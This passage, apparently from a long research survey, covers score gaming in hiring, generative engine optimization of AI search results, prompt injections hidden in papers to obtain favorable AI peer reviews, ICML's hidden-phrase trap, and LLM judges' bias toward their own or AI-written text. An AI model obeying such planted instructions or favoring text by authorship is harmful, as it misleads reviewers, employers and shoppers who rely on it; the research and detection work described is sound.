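Writers also differ in how good they are at gaming a score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes a person's natural action, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, from their gaming ability. A high score can come from either. As the stakes rise, the score shows more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists worked out what an evaluator should do about this. In a simplified version of their model, a feature has the value

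$$x = q + wg$$

Here q is the quality of the text, g is the writer's gaming ability, and w is the weight the evaluator gives the feature. Writers game more when the weight is higher because they have more to gain. Suppose one writer produces text of quality 8 and has no gaming ability, while another produces text of quality 6 and has a gaming ability of 3. With a weight of 1, their features are 8 and 9, so the worse text ranks first. With a weight of 0.59, their features are 8 and about 7.8, so the better text ranks first.

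The evaluator estimates quality by multiplying x by w and adding a constant. If quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error of the estimate, with the best constant, is:

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Weight | Error from ignoring quality | Error from gaming | Total |
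|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the feature) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 (assume nobody games) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (keep refitting to new data) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

An evaluator who assumes that nobody games the feature does no better here than one who ignores it. Most of the improvement comes from refitting the weight as writers respond, until it stops changing at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the evaluator should choose an even lower weight.

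Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes some discipline, because writers then game less, the feature becomes more reliable, and the new data suggest a weight of about 0.74. An evaluator who raises the weight to match will lose the benefit. Competition makes restraint harder, since a bank that uses credit information less than its rivals do is at a disadvantage. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) considers scores with several features, such as credit scores. A borrower can spread the same spending over more cards to look less indebted without becoming any less likely to default.

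In this model, gaming wouldn't make scores less informative if everyone were equally good at it. All the scores would rise by the same amount, which the evaluator could subtract. Scores could therefore be more informative when a tool helps everyone equally than when only some people know about it.

The model also assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik point out that their result can reverse if the evaluator cares about it enough, and *Stakes and Signals*, a study from Brazil, suggests why an evaluator might care. It compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if rich students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did in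 college.

Perhaps preparing for the exam took diligence that also helped at university, or perhaps the students who took the low-stakes version didn't try very hard. IELTS coaching, by contrast, seems to have done little for students' general English. An evaluator therefore needs to find out whether the skills that raise a score are useful for anything else.

### Help with spelling and grammar

Employers might prefer a well-written application for two reasons. Under what researchers call the clarity view, good writing makes it easier to see what an applicant can do. Under the signaling view, good writing is itself evidence of ability, because a less able applicant couldn't easily have produced it. Writing help should improve hiring if the clarity view is right, but mislead employers if the signaling view is right.

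Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, tested this on a large online job market. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people began registering. The researchers randomly gave half of them a tool that underlined errors in their profiles, which served as their résumés, and suggested corrections. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and received the site's approval.

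Employers hired about 3.1% of the people without the tool in their first month and 3.3% of those with it, an increase of 8% (confidence interval 3% to 13%). The people with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the change probably came from how employers saw them. Among those who got work, people with the tool also had higher hourly wages than people without it, by 8.4% in the 2023 working paper and 10% in the published version. The tool mostly helped the worst spellers. On average, it raised the share of correctly spelled words by only about a tenth of a percentage point, although it also reduced other errors, such as confusing similar words.

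Employers privately rated workers from both groups at about 8.84 out of 10. If the tool had hidden a useful signal, employers should have been disappointed with the people they hired, but the ratings show no sign of that.

This is weaker evidence against the signaling view than it looks, because the extra hires made up only about 7% of all hires in the group with the tool. If employers had rated each of them one point lower, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is within the margin of error. The researchers calculated that they could have detected extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, but that estimate seems optimistic.

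The experiment also can't show whether the additional people hired took jobs that other applicants would have gotten. If they did, the benefit would shrink as more people used the tool, much as self-praise stopped helping in the résumé-ranking experiment once most candidates had added it.

### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

In Michael Spence's 1973 signaling model, a signal works because able people can produce it more easily than others can. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a specific proposal for it, while someone who doesn't will find this harder and may not bother. The employer can then learn something about the programmer from the proposal, even if its contents are useless.

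Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for such signals in 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants send a short proposal and name a price. The researchers had a language model grade each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, and counted double. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. Proposals copied from an applicant's own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The researchers estimated effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

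| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Average grade, from 0 to 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average grade with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Applicants who spent more time | Got higher grades | Got lower grades if they used the site's tool |
| A better grade predicted a five-star job | Yes | No |
| More effort predicted a five-star job | Yes | Yes |

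After ChatGPT, effort was still a good sign that an applicant would do the job well, but employers could no longer infer effort from the proposal. The proposals' grades varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all become alike. Employers could still tell a specific proposal from a vague one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do the job well.

This is a comparison over time rather than an experiment, and other things changed too. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which might have led employers to read each one less carefully. However, the average grade jumped when Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between applicants. The link between grades and hiring, which had begun to weaken after ChatGPT's release, then weakened further.

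To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Average wages fell by 5%, and the cheaper labor roughly made up for employers' worse hiring choices.

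The simulation removes this signal entirely, but real employers still gave proposals some weight. The model also infers ability from applicants' prices and effort. The 19% is therefore an estimate of what losing the signal completely would do, not a count of able people who lost work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI tool's launch more closely, using 5.8 million applications to the same site from eight months of 2023. Only people with certain paid memberships could use the tool, which let the researchers compare how applicants with and without access changed. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job description. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by an estimated 1.31. Access also seemed to increase an applicant's chance of hearing back by about 5%, but this result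 was not robust.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. An applicant who still read each job description carefully therefore got less credit for doing so. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner. But Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. They treat this as preliminary, and the totals could have stayed the same even if different people got the jobs.

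They also summarize a laboratory experiment by Cowgill and colleagues (2026), which found that generative AI can make employers less accurate at screening applicants. This finding and the Freelancer.com data make it fairly likely that AI-written applications can hide useful information, but how much this harms employers is less certain.

### When writing help informs the reader

The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. People in Wiles and colleagues' experiment used one profile for every application, so it couldn't show how carefully they had read any particular job post. The tool could only correct what they had written, not write a proposal for them. On Freelancer.com, a good proposal was informative because someone had to read the post to write it, and the AI tool removed that need.

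The studies also differ in what employers knew. In 2021, new users with corrected spelling were a small part of the job market, and employers had no reason to trust good spelling less. By 2024, employers had good reason to doubt a tailored proposal. An experiment that helps only some applicants shows the effect of that help while employers still interpret applications as they did before. It may be a poor guide to a market in which everyone has the same help.

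Galdin and Silbert found that employers were willing to pay for tailoring before ChatGPT, but detected no such willingness for more general qualities, including clear English. Wiles and colleagues, however, found that fixing errors helped. This difference is harder to explain. Employers may care less about a programmer's grammar than a designer's or a writer's. A grade that combines grammar with experience and tone could also hide the effect of removing a few bad mistakes.

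An employer may or may not learn something useful from a cover letter written with AI. A programmer from Pakistan might use AI to explain in good English how she fixed a website similar to the employer's. Another applicant might use the same tool without reading the job post and get an equally fluent letter. Cui and colleagues found that most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. When the same person spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. People may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the whole difference, but the result is consistent with applicants' own knowledge improving their letters.

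Employers have responded much as one would expect from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by relying more on reputation, which is harder to fake. After the tool's launch, the correlation between an applicant's reputation on the site and hearing back rose by 22%. Reputation comes from past jobs and reviews, which a chatbot can't supply. Newcomers have neither, and a careful proposal used to be one of the few ways for them to stand out. They also make up a growing share of applicants. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterward.

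## Text written for AI assistants and AI reviewers

Someone who asks an AI assistant for a good office chair may never see a list of web pages. The assistant turns the question into search queries, retrieves some pages and writes an answer based on them, usually with links. Researchers call such a system a generative engine. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing content so that these systems cite or recommend it more often. Retrieval still works much like an ordinary search, so a page about chairs has to look relevant to the query. But a language model then selects which chairs to mention, and its selection can depend on an argument, a confident tone or a direct instruction as well as on keywords.

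Some peer reviewers give the scientific papers they are judging to a chatbot, and a few authors have hidden instructions for the chatbot in their papers.

### The first GEO experiments

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the practice its name. They built a simple generative engine that took the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5 write an answer citing them. For each of about 1,000 test questions, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model edit it in one of nine ways. They then measured how much of the answer came from that page:

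$$V = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\, e^{-pos(s)/n}}{\sum_{s} |s|}$$

The top sum covers the sentences that cite the page, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. In an answer of four equally long sentences, a citation in the first sentence counts about twice as much as one in the last. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the cited pages' shares added up to 100%.

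| Edit | Average share of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

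Aggarwal and colleagues found that keyword stuffing, an old web search tactic, made pages less visible. It also reduced visibility by 9% in a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. But when they had GPT-3.5 rate how prominent and influential each citation was, keyword stuffing raised the average rating on Perplexity from 24.7 to 28.1.

The most successful edits add material such as figures and quotations, which careful readers also want if it is genuine. In one example, the editing model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots and jobs. The engine had only five pages to work from, so it couldn't have checked the figure.

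When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the answer drawn from the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, while the top page's share fell by 30%. They saw this as an opportunity for small websites. But the shares still have to add up to 100%, and a page that starts with a small share can double it without gaining much. Pages ranked sixth or lower were not included.

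### Comparing the methods in 2026

Later researchers invented many more methods, mostly for product recommendations, but each team tested its methods differently. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 of them under the same conditions in *GEO-BENCH*. They had a language model rank short lists, usually of ten items, and edited the description of one item at a time, for 729 items in total. Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list ten times and used the edited item's median rank.

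The table converts the average gains on their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, into places in a list of ten.

| Type of edit | Places gained | Items moved into first place |
|---|---|---|
| Text refined by repeated trials on the model | 1.6 | 24% |
| Rewriting in several persuasive styles at once | 1.1 | 22% |
| Adding quotations | 0.9 | 15% |
| Adding statistics | 0.8 | 10% |
| A persuasive addition written without any trials | 0.5 | 7% |
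| Text computed from the model's internal workings | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0% to 10% |

Access to the model's internal workings helped least, probably because the resulting text was tuned to one set of instructions and failed when they changed. Ordinary persuasive prose worked better across different instructions. Adding quotations also made items rank higher with the three other language models in the study, but lower with a conventional program that scores how well a text matches a query. Language models seem to respond to features that this older kind of software doesn't measure.

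The gains are much smaller than some earlier studies suggest. When Nimase and colleagues tested texts from one method using its inventors' own software, the average gain was five times as large as under the shared conditions. The software differed in several ways, including how it worded the query and listed the products, so they couldn't tell which difference caused the larger gain.

They also asked another language model whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, it flagged about three-quarters of those with added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those rewritten in an authoritative tone, which is hard to distinguish from normal advertising. Such a filter might be more likely to flag a seller who honestly added a battery's test results than one who called the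 battery "the ultimate choice".

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report far larger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected the top ten Amazon results for products in 15 categories and tried to promote the last product in each list. Without added text, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3 mostly kept Amazon's order, and the last product never reached the top five. With the best type of added text for each model, the last product reached first place 80.3% of the time, the top three 86.6% and the top five 91.4%.

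The most successful texts imitated either a shopper's reasoning or a customer's review. Jin and colleagues refined each text by repeatedly testing it on the model they wanted to influence. They gave the product lists directly to the models and changed nothing on Amazon. A real seller would not know which rival products the assistant would retrieve or exactly how the shopper would phrase the question.

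Optimizing pages for an AI search engine doesn't have to make its answers worse. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a system that learns an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to suit them. This made the pages more visible without lowering the quality of the engine's answers. In *E-GEO* (2025), researchers added an instruction for the engine to flag questionable content. Obvious manipulation then counted against a text, and the texts that did best tended to be ordinary prose. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, changing what the evaluator rewarded changed which kinds of writing were worthwhile.

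### What happens on live services

Most of these experiments start after the assistant has found the edited page. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that comparing methods on a fixed set of retrieved pages has become standard. On the real web, persuasive wording doesn't help a page that the assistant doesn't retrieve.

In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the websites and blogs of four companies that sell GEO: Profound, AirOps, Goodie AI and AthenaHQ. These companies use language models to generate many versions of the questions customers might ask, then write content to match each one. This resembles what Google calls scaled content abuse. They publish the content on the client's site and on outside sites such as Reddit, then keep asking AI assistants the same questions to see whether the client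 appears in the answers.

These checks are closer than a laboratory ranking to what a client cares about, but the companies disclose little about their methods. A brand may also appear more often after a campaign because the assistant changed or because of ordinary publicity. Wen and colleagues found only one study that had tested live assistants among the academic studies they compared, and it used websites the researchers had made for the purpose.

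A tracking service collected more than 100,000 answers from live AI services between March and May 2026 and found large differences between brands. Household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers at the first check, mid-sized brands in 44%, and small ones in 11%. Ranked "best of" lists were the most-cited type of page, with about 21% of citations. These figures can't establish whether getting into more lists would help a small brand, because famous brands have many other advantages.

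Ranking well on Google may not be enough either. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked four AI systems 1,000 questions such as "Rank the best laptops from 1 to 10". On average, only 4% of the websites used by either GPT-4o or Google's top ten were used by both. Perplexity had the highest overlap with Google, at 15%. The AI systems cited independent media more than Google did, and forums and social media less. Three of them also tended to cite newer pages than Google did, which could encourage site owners to update their pages, or to change only the dates on them.

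There is also evidence of people trying to deceive live assistants. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links with hidden prompts to recommend particular companies. They also cite a case in China, recorded by the OECD, in which AI systems allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after someone planted misleading content. Neither case shows how often such attempts succeed.

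### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained instructions, hidden in white or extremely small text, asking AI tools for good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found one more such paper. Of the 18 papers, ten asked for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including trivial weaknesses for the AI to mention.

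These are only the authors who forgot to remove the text before posting a public copy. Conferences don't publish most of the files they receive, so outsiders can't count the rest. Many of the instructions were almost identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other. One author told the Blog of the APA that the idea came from a post on X (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025).

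Some authors defended the hidden text. A professor at Waseda University told Nikkei Asia that it was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI", which many conferences forbid. The author who spoke to the Blog of the APA had previously had a paper rejected after a review that looked AI-written, and the editors had not replaced the reviewer. This author compared the hidden text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. A co-author of another paper, at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn.

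Lin replies that a genuine trap would not benefit the person who sets it. For instance, an author could tell the AI to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without earning a better score. The author who made the hot sauce comparison agreed that a neutral instruction would have been safer, but pointed out that a reviewer who noticed it could easily get around it. Hot sauce also hurts only the thief, while an undeserved good review could hurt other authors by helping a weak paper take a better one's place at the conference.

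It isn't clear how well the instructions work. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden text had no effect when the user asked the model for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable, while others are much more resistant.

### Conference rules and conference traps

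In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) said in *Publication Ethics* that hiding a prompt to obtain a favorable review is scientific misconduct. The organizers compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. They had found a handful of cases among papers already accepted, but did not reject them because the conference was about a week away.

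ICML's rules for 2026 were stricter. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, if a paper contains a hidden prompt, ICML can reject every paper its authors submitted that year, even if some of them didn't know about the prompt. ICML also told reviewers that it would scan papers for hidden prompts. In February it clarified that it would not punish authors who used them only to detect AI use by reviewers.

ICML then used hidden text itself, as its organizers describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers had agreed to use no AI, while others could use it to help them understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML put an invisible instruction in every paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. It chose the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than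 one in ten billion.

The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. A person checked each review in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. ICML removed the reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own papers, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews. The rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must have been higher, since the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it. The method missed anyone who rewrote the AI's text or noticed the instruction, and news of the trap was public for most of the review period. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, though most did more than 80% of the time in earlier tests. ICML calculated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review as 0.0001.

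NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, tried something similar later in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected that the trap treated reviewers as suspects. Auer had at first rejected a paper, thinking its authors had added the hidden text. One of the phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write, so by itself it would be much weaker evidence than a random pair from a long list. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details.

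The bans haven't stopped authors from hiding prompts in their papers. As of July 2025, Lin had found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. In October 2026, a Taylor & Francis journal published a paper containing instructions to write a positive review and avoid negative comments (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). The publisher retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). In another case, the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure in a preprint, but the journal version no longer contained it (Retraction Watch, *‘Give this paper a good review’*, 2026).

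Hidden prompts have also appeared in court documents. An August 2026 post in *prompt injection*, a set of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Moody, describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid prompts in filings and, once caught, hid more.

### Rewording without hidden text

Conferences can ban hidden prompts but not edits to an abstract, which are part of normal writing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested whether rephrasing the abstract alone would improve a paper's AI reviews. The most effective rewrites raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Rewriting took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper, and didn't require knowing which model would review the paper.

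The AI reviewers gave the rewritten abstracts higher scores for presentation, which clearer writing might deserve, but also for soundness and significance, although the research hadn't changed. An editor would find it hard to tell such a rewrite from ordinary polishing, and an author who asked a chatbot to improve an abstract might get some of the same benefit without intending to game the review.

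This will matter more if journals and conferences officially adopt AI reviews, and the case for adopting them has grown stronger. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The AAAI-26 conference added a labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Those reviews had no scores for authors to try to raise, but a flattering review could still influence the people making the decision. Like essay scorers, an AI reviewer could judge papers written in good faith very well and still be easy to game.

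### Writing openly for AI

Some writers address AI systems openly. One edit that Nimase and colleagues tested put a summary for language models at the top of a product description. It raised products by about 0.7 places in a list of ten, and people might find such a summary useful too.

Others hope to reach models that don't exist yet. The economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Gwern Branwen have said that they write partly for AI. Cowen wants future systems to know his ideas, while Branwen sees publishing online as a way to influence what later models are like, since developers train them on text from the web.

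Companies have a commercial reason to want to be in the training data. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank well-known products such as SUVs, on average 16% of the brands it listed did not appear in any of the passages it had retrieved. The model had presumably learned about them in training. Swapping the names of two brands throughout the passages also changed the rankings less for well-known brands than for obscure ones. But shuffling the passages changed the rankings almost as much as swapping the names, so the swaps are weak evidence about how much the model relied on what the passages said.

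Writers who try to influence models through training data get less feedback than a GEO company, which can ask an assistant the same question again the next day. They may wait months or years for a new model, and even then they can't easily tell whether it learned something from their essay or from someone else's. One essay is also a tiny part of a model's training data, though it could matter more on a subject few others have written about.

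## AI evaluators that prefer AI-written text

An AI reviewer may rate an abstract higher after a chatbot rewrites it because the writing is better, or because it resembles the reviewer's own. Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favor text it wrote. AI–AI bias is a broader tendency of language models to favor text by any language model over text by people. If an employer's software has AI–AI bias, any good chatbot will help a job applicant, but if it has self-preference, the applicant needs the model that the employer uses.

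### Measuring self-preference

To test for self-preference, researchers usually give a model two versions of the same content, one of which it wrote, and ask it to choose the better one. They show each pair in both orders or randomize the order, to cancel out any preference for a position. They also need to control for quality, because the model's own text may be better.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) first linked a model's preference for its own text to its ability to recognize that text. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those by people or the other models. All three favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. But Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries,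 compared with 25% for GPT-4, so Llama 2's choices depended mostly on position.

In one study, GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own.

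This is good evidence of a connection, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that models prefer a text because they recognize it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites later work that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. A judge may favor its own text without recognizing it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges rate a text higher the more likely they would be to write it themselves, in which case text from a similar model would also score well. Telling AI text from human text is a different skill, and the best closed models now do it as well as specialized detectors, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

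### 2,245 résumés with new summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested self-preference on 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine language models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The researchers measured self-preference as a difference:

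$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{chooses its own}) - P(\text{chooses the human one})$$

The larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% after adjustment for quality. GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Two smaller models had a weaker preference, and the smallest had none.

The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, the use of long words and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. These are proxies for good writing, and two summaries can match on all of them even if one makes a worse case for the candidate. Second, they had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B still chose their own summaries when people had preferred the human-written ones. But only three people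 judged each type of comparison, and each saw just 30 pairs.

Neither control fully accounts for differences in content. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, but the judges saw only the two summaries. In one example, the applicant's own summary asks for a job in customer service and mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree, a second language and top customer satisfaction ratings, all from elsewhere in the résumé. A recruiter who saw only these two summaries might reasonably choose the second.

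Xu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which each model reworded the applicant's summary after being told not to add or remove information. The table shows their regression results for both tests, converted to the same measure.

| Judge | Self-preference, new summary | Self-preference, reworded summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78% | 47% |
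| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |

The preference was weaker for every model in the table but still strong. GPT-4o chose its reworded version about 74% of the time. Some of those choices may have been fair, since rewording can fix clumsy sentences.

Models did not consistently favor their own summaries over those of other models. Before any adjustment for quality, GPT-4o favored its own summaries over LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 45 percentage points, but favored DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 39. After the adjustment for text features, only DeepSeek-V3 favored itself against both rivals, by 12 and 15.5 points. No model had to choose between a human summary and another model's, so much of what the researchers call self-preference against people could be AI–AI bias, a preference for AI-written text in general.

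They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In each round, a model read two summaries of each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and chose four finalists from the ten summaries. The model's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture. These figures apply to a pool in which half the applicants use the employer's model.

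Two simple fixes reduced the bias. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered self-preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Letting two small models vote alongside the judge lowered it further, to between 23% and 30%. But the smaller of the two chose almost at random, and the other did little better. Replacing them with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias, along with the judge's ability to pick the better candidate. The researchers did not report whether the vote still chose good summaries.

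### Products, papers and films

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with people's. It paired human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films with alternatives written by five models. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written version.

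| Item | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The researchers counted a preference as bias only if models chose AI text more often than people did. By that standard, the bias was largest for products, where they also controlled the content most carefully. GPT-4 first extracted the facts from each human description, and the models wrote their own versions from those facts. For films, the models got only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in substance as well as style.

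Only 13 people took part, about six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers. Their choices also can't establish which description was better. But an assistant that shops for someone should presumably choose what that person would, and for products the models' preferences were very different from the participants'.

Żatuchin reanalyzed the same data to see whether the models favored their own text. Each of the five models had judged text from all five, so Żatuchin could compare how often a model chose its own text over the human version with how often it chose another model's. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time. The data are consistent with a self-preference of two or three points, but not with one anywhere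 near as large as the shared preference for AI text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculations use public data.

### Is the AI text better?

The main objection to all this research is that a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were right. Harmful bias remained mainly where the judge itself had answered the question wrong.

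Even that remaining bias may have little to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a math problem will also struggle to judge two solutions to it, and may pick its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. When a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge again:

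$$\text{excess} = P(\text{votes for its own bad answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's bad answer})$$

On one set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning against right ones, 20 percentage points more than the roughly 34% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed no self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance, 2 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

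Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In their abstract, they seem to give this figure as 89.6%, but their detailed results support 10.4%. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked remained statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'.

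*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of equal quality. According to Żatuchin, eight of the 20 judges favored their own answers and nine favored other models' answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) labeled texts as the judge's own or another's and found that the label alone can shift scores.

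Together, these studies suggest that a strong preference for their own text is uncommon among AI evaluators. They provide much less evidence about AI–AI bias, because the control text in Roytburg and colleagues' study was also written by AI. A judge that favored all AI prose equally would pass their test and could still reject a good cover letter written by a human. Quality is also harder to establish for a cover letter than for a math answer.

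### Cover letters from eleven models

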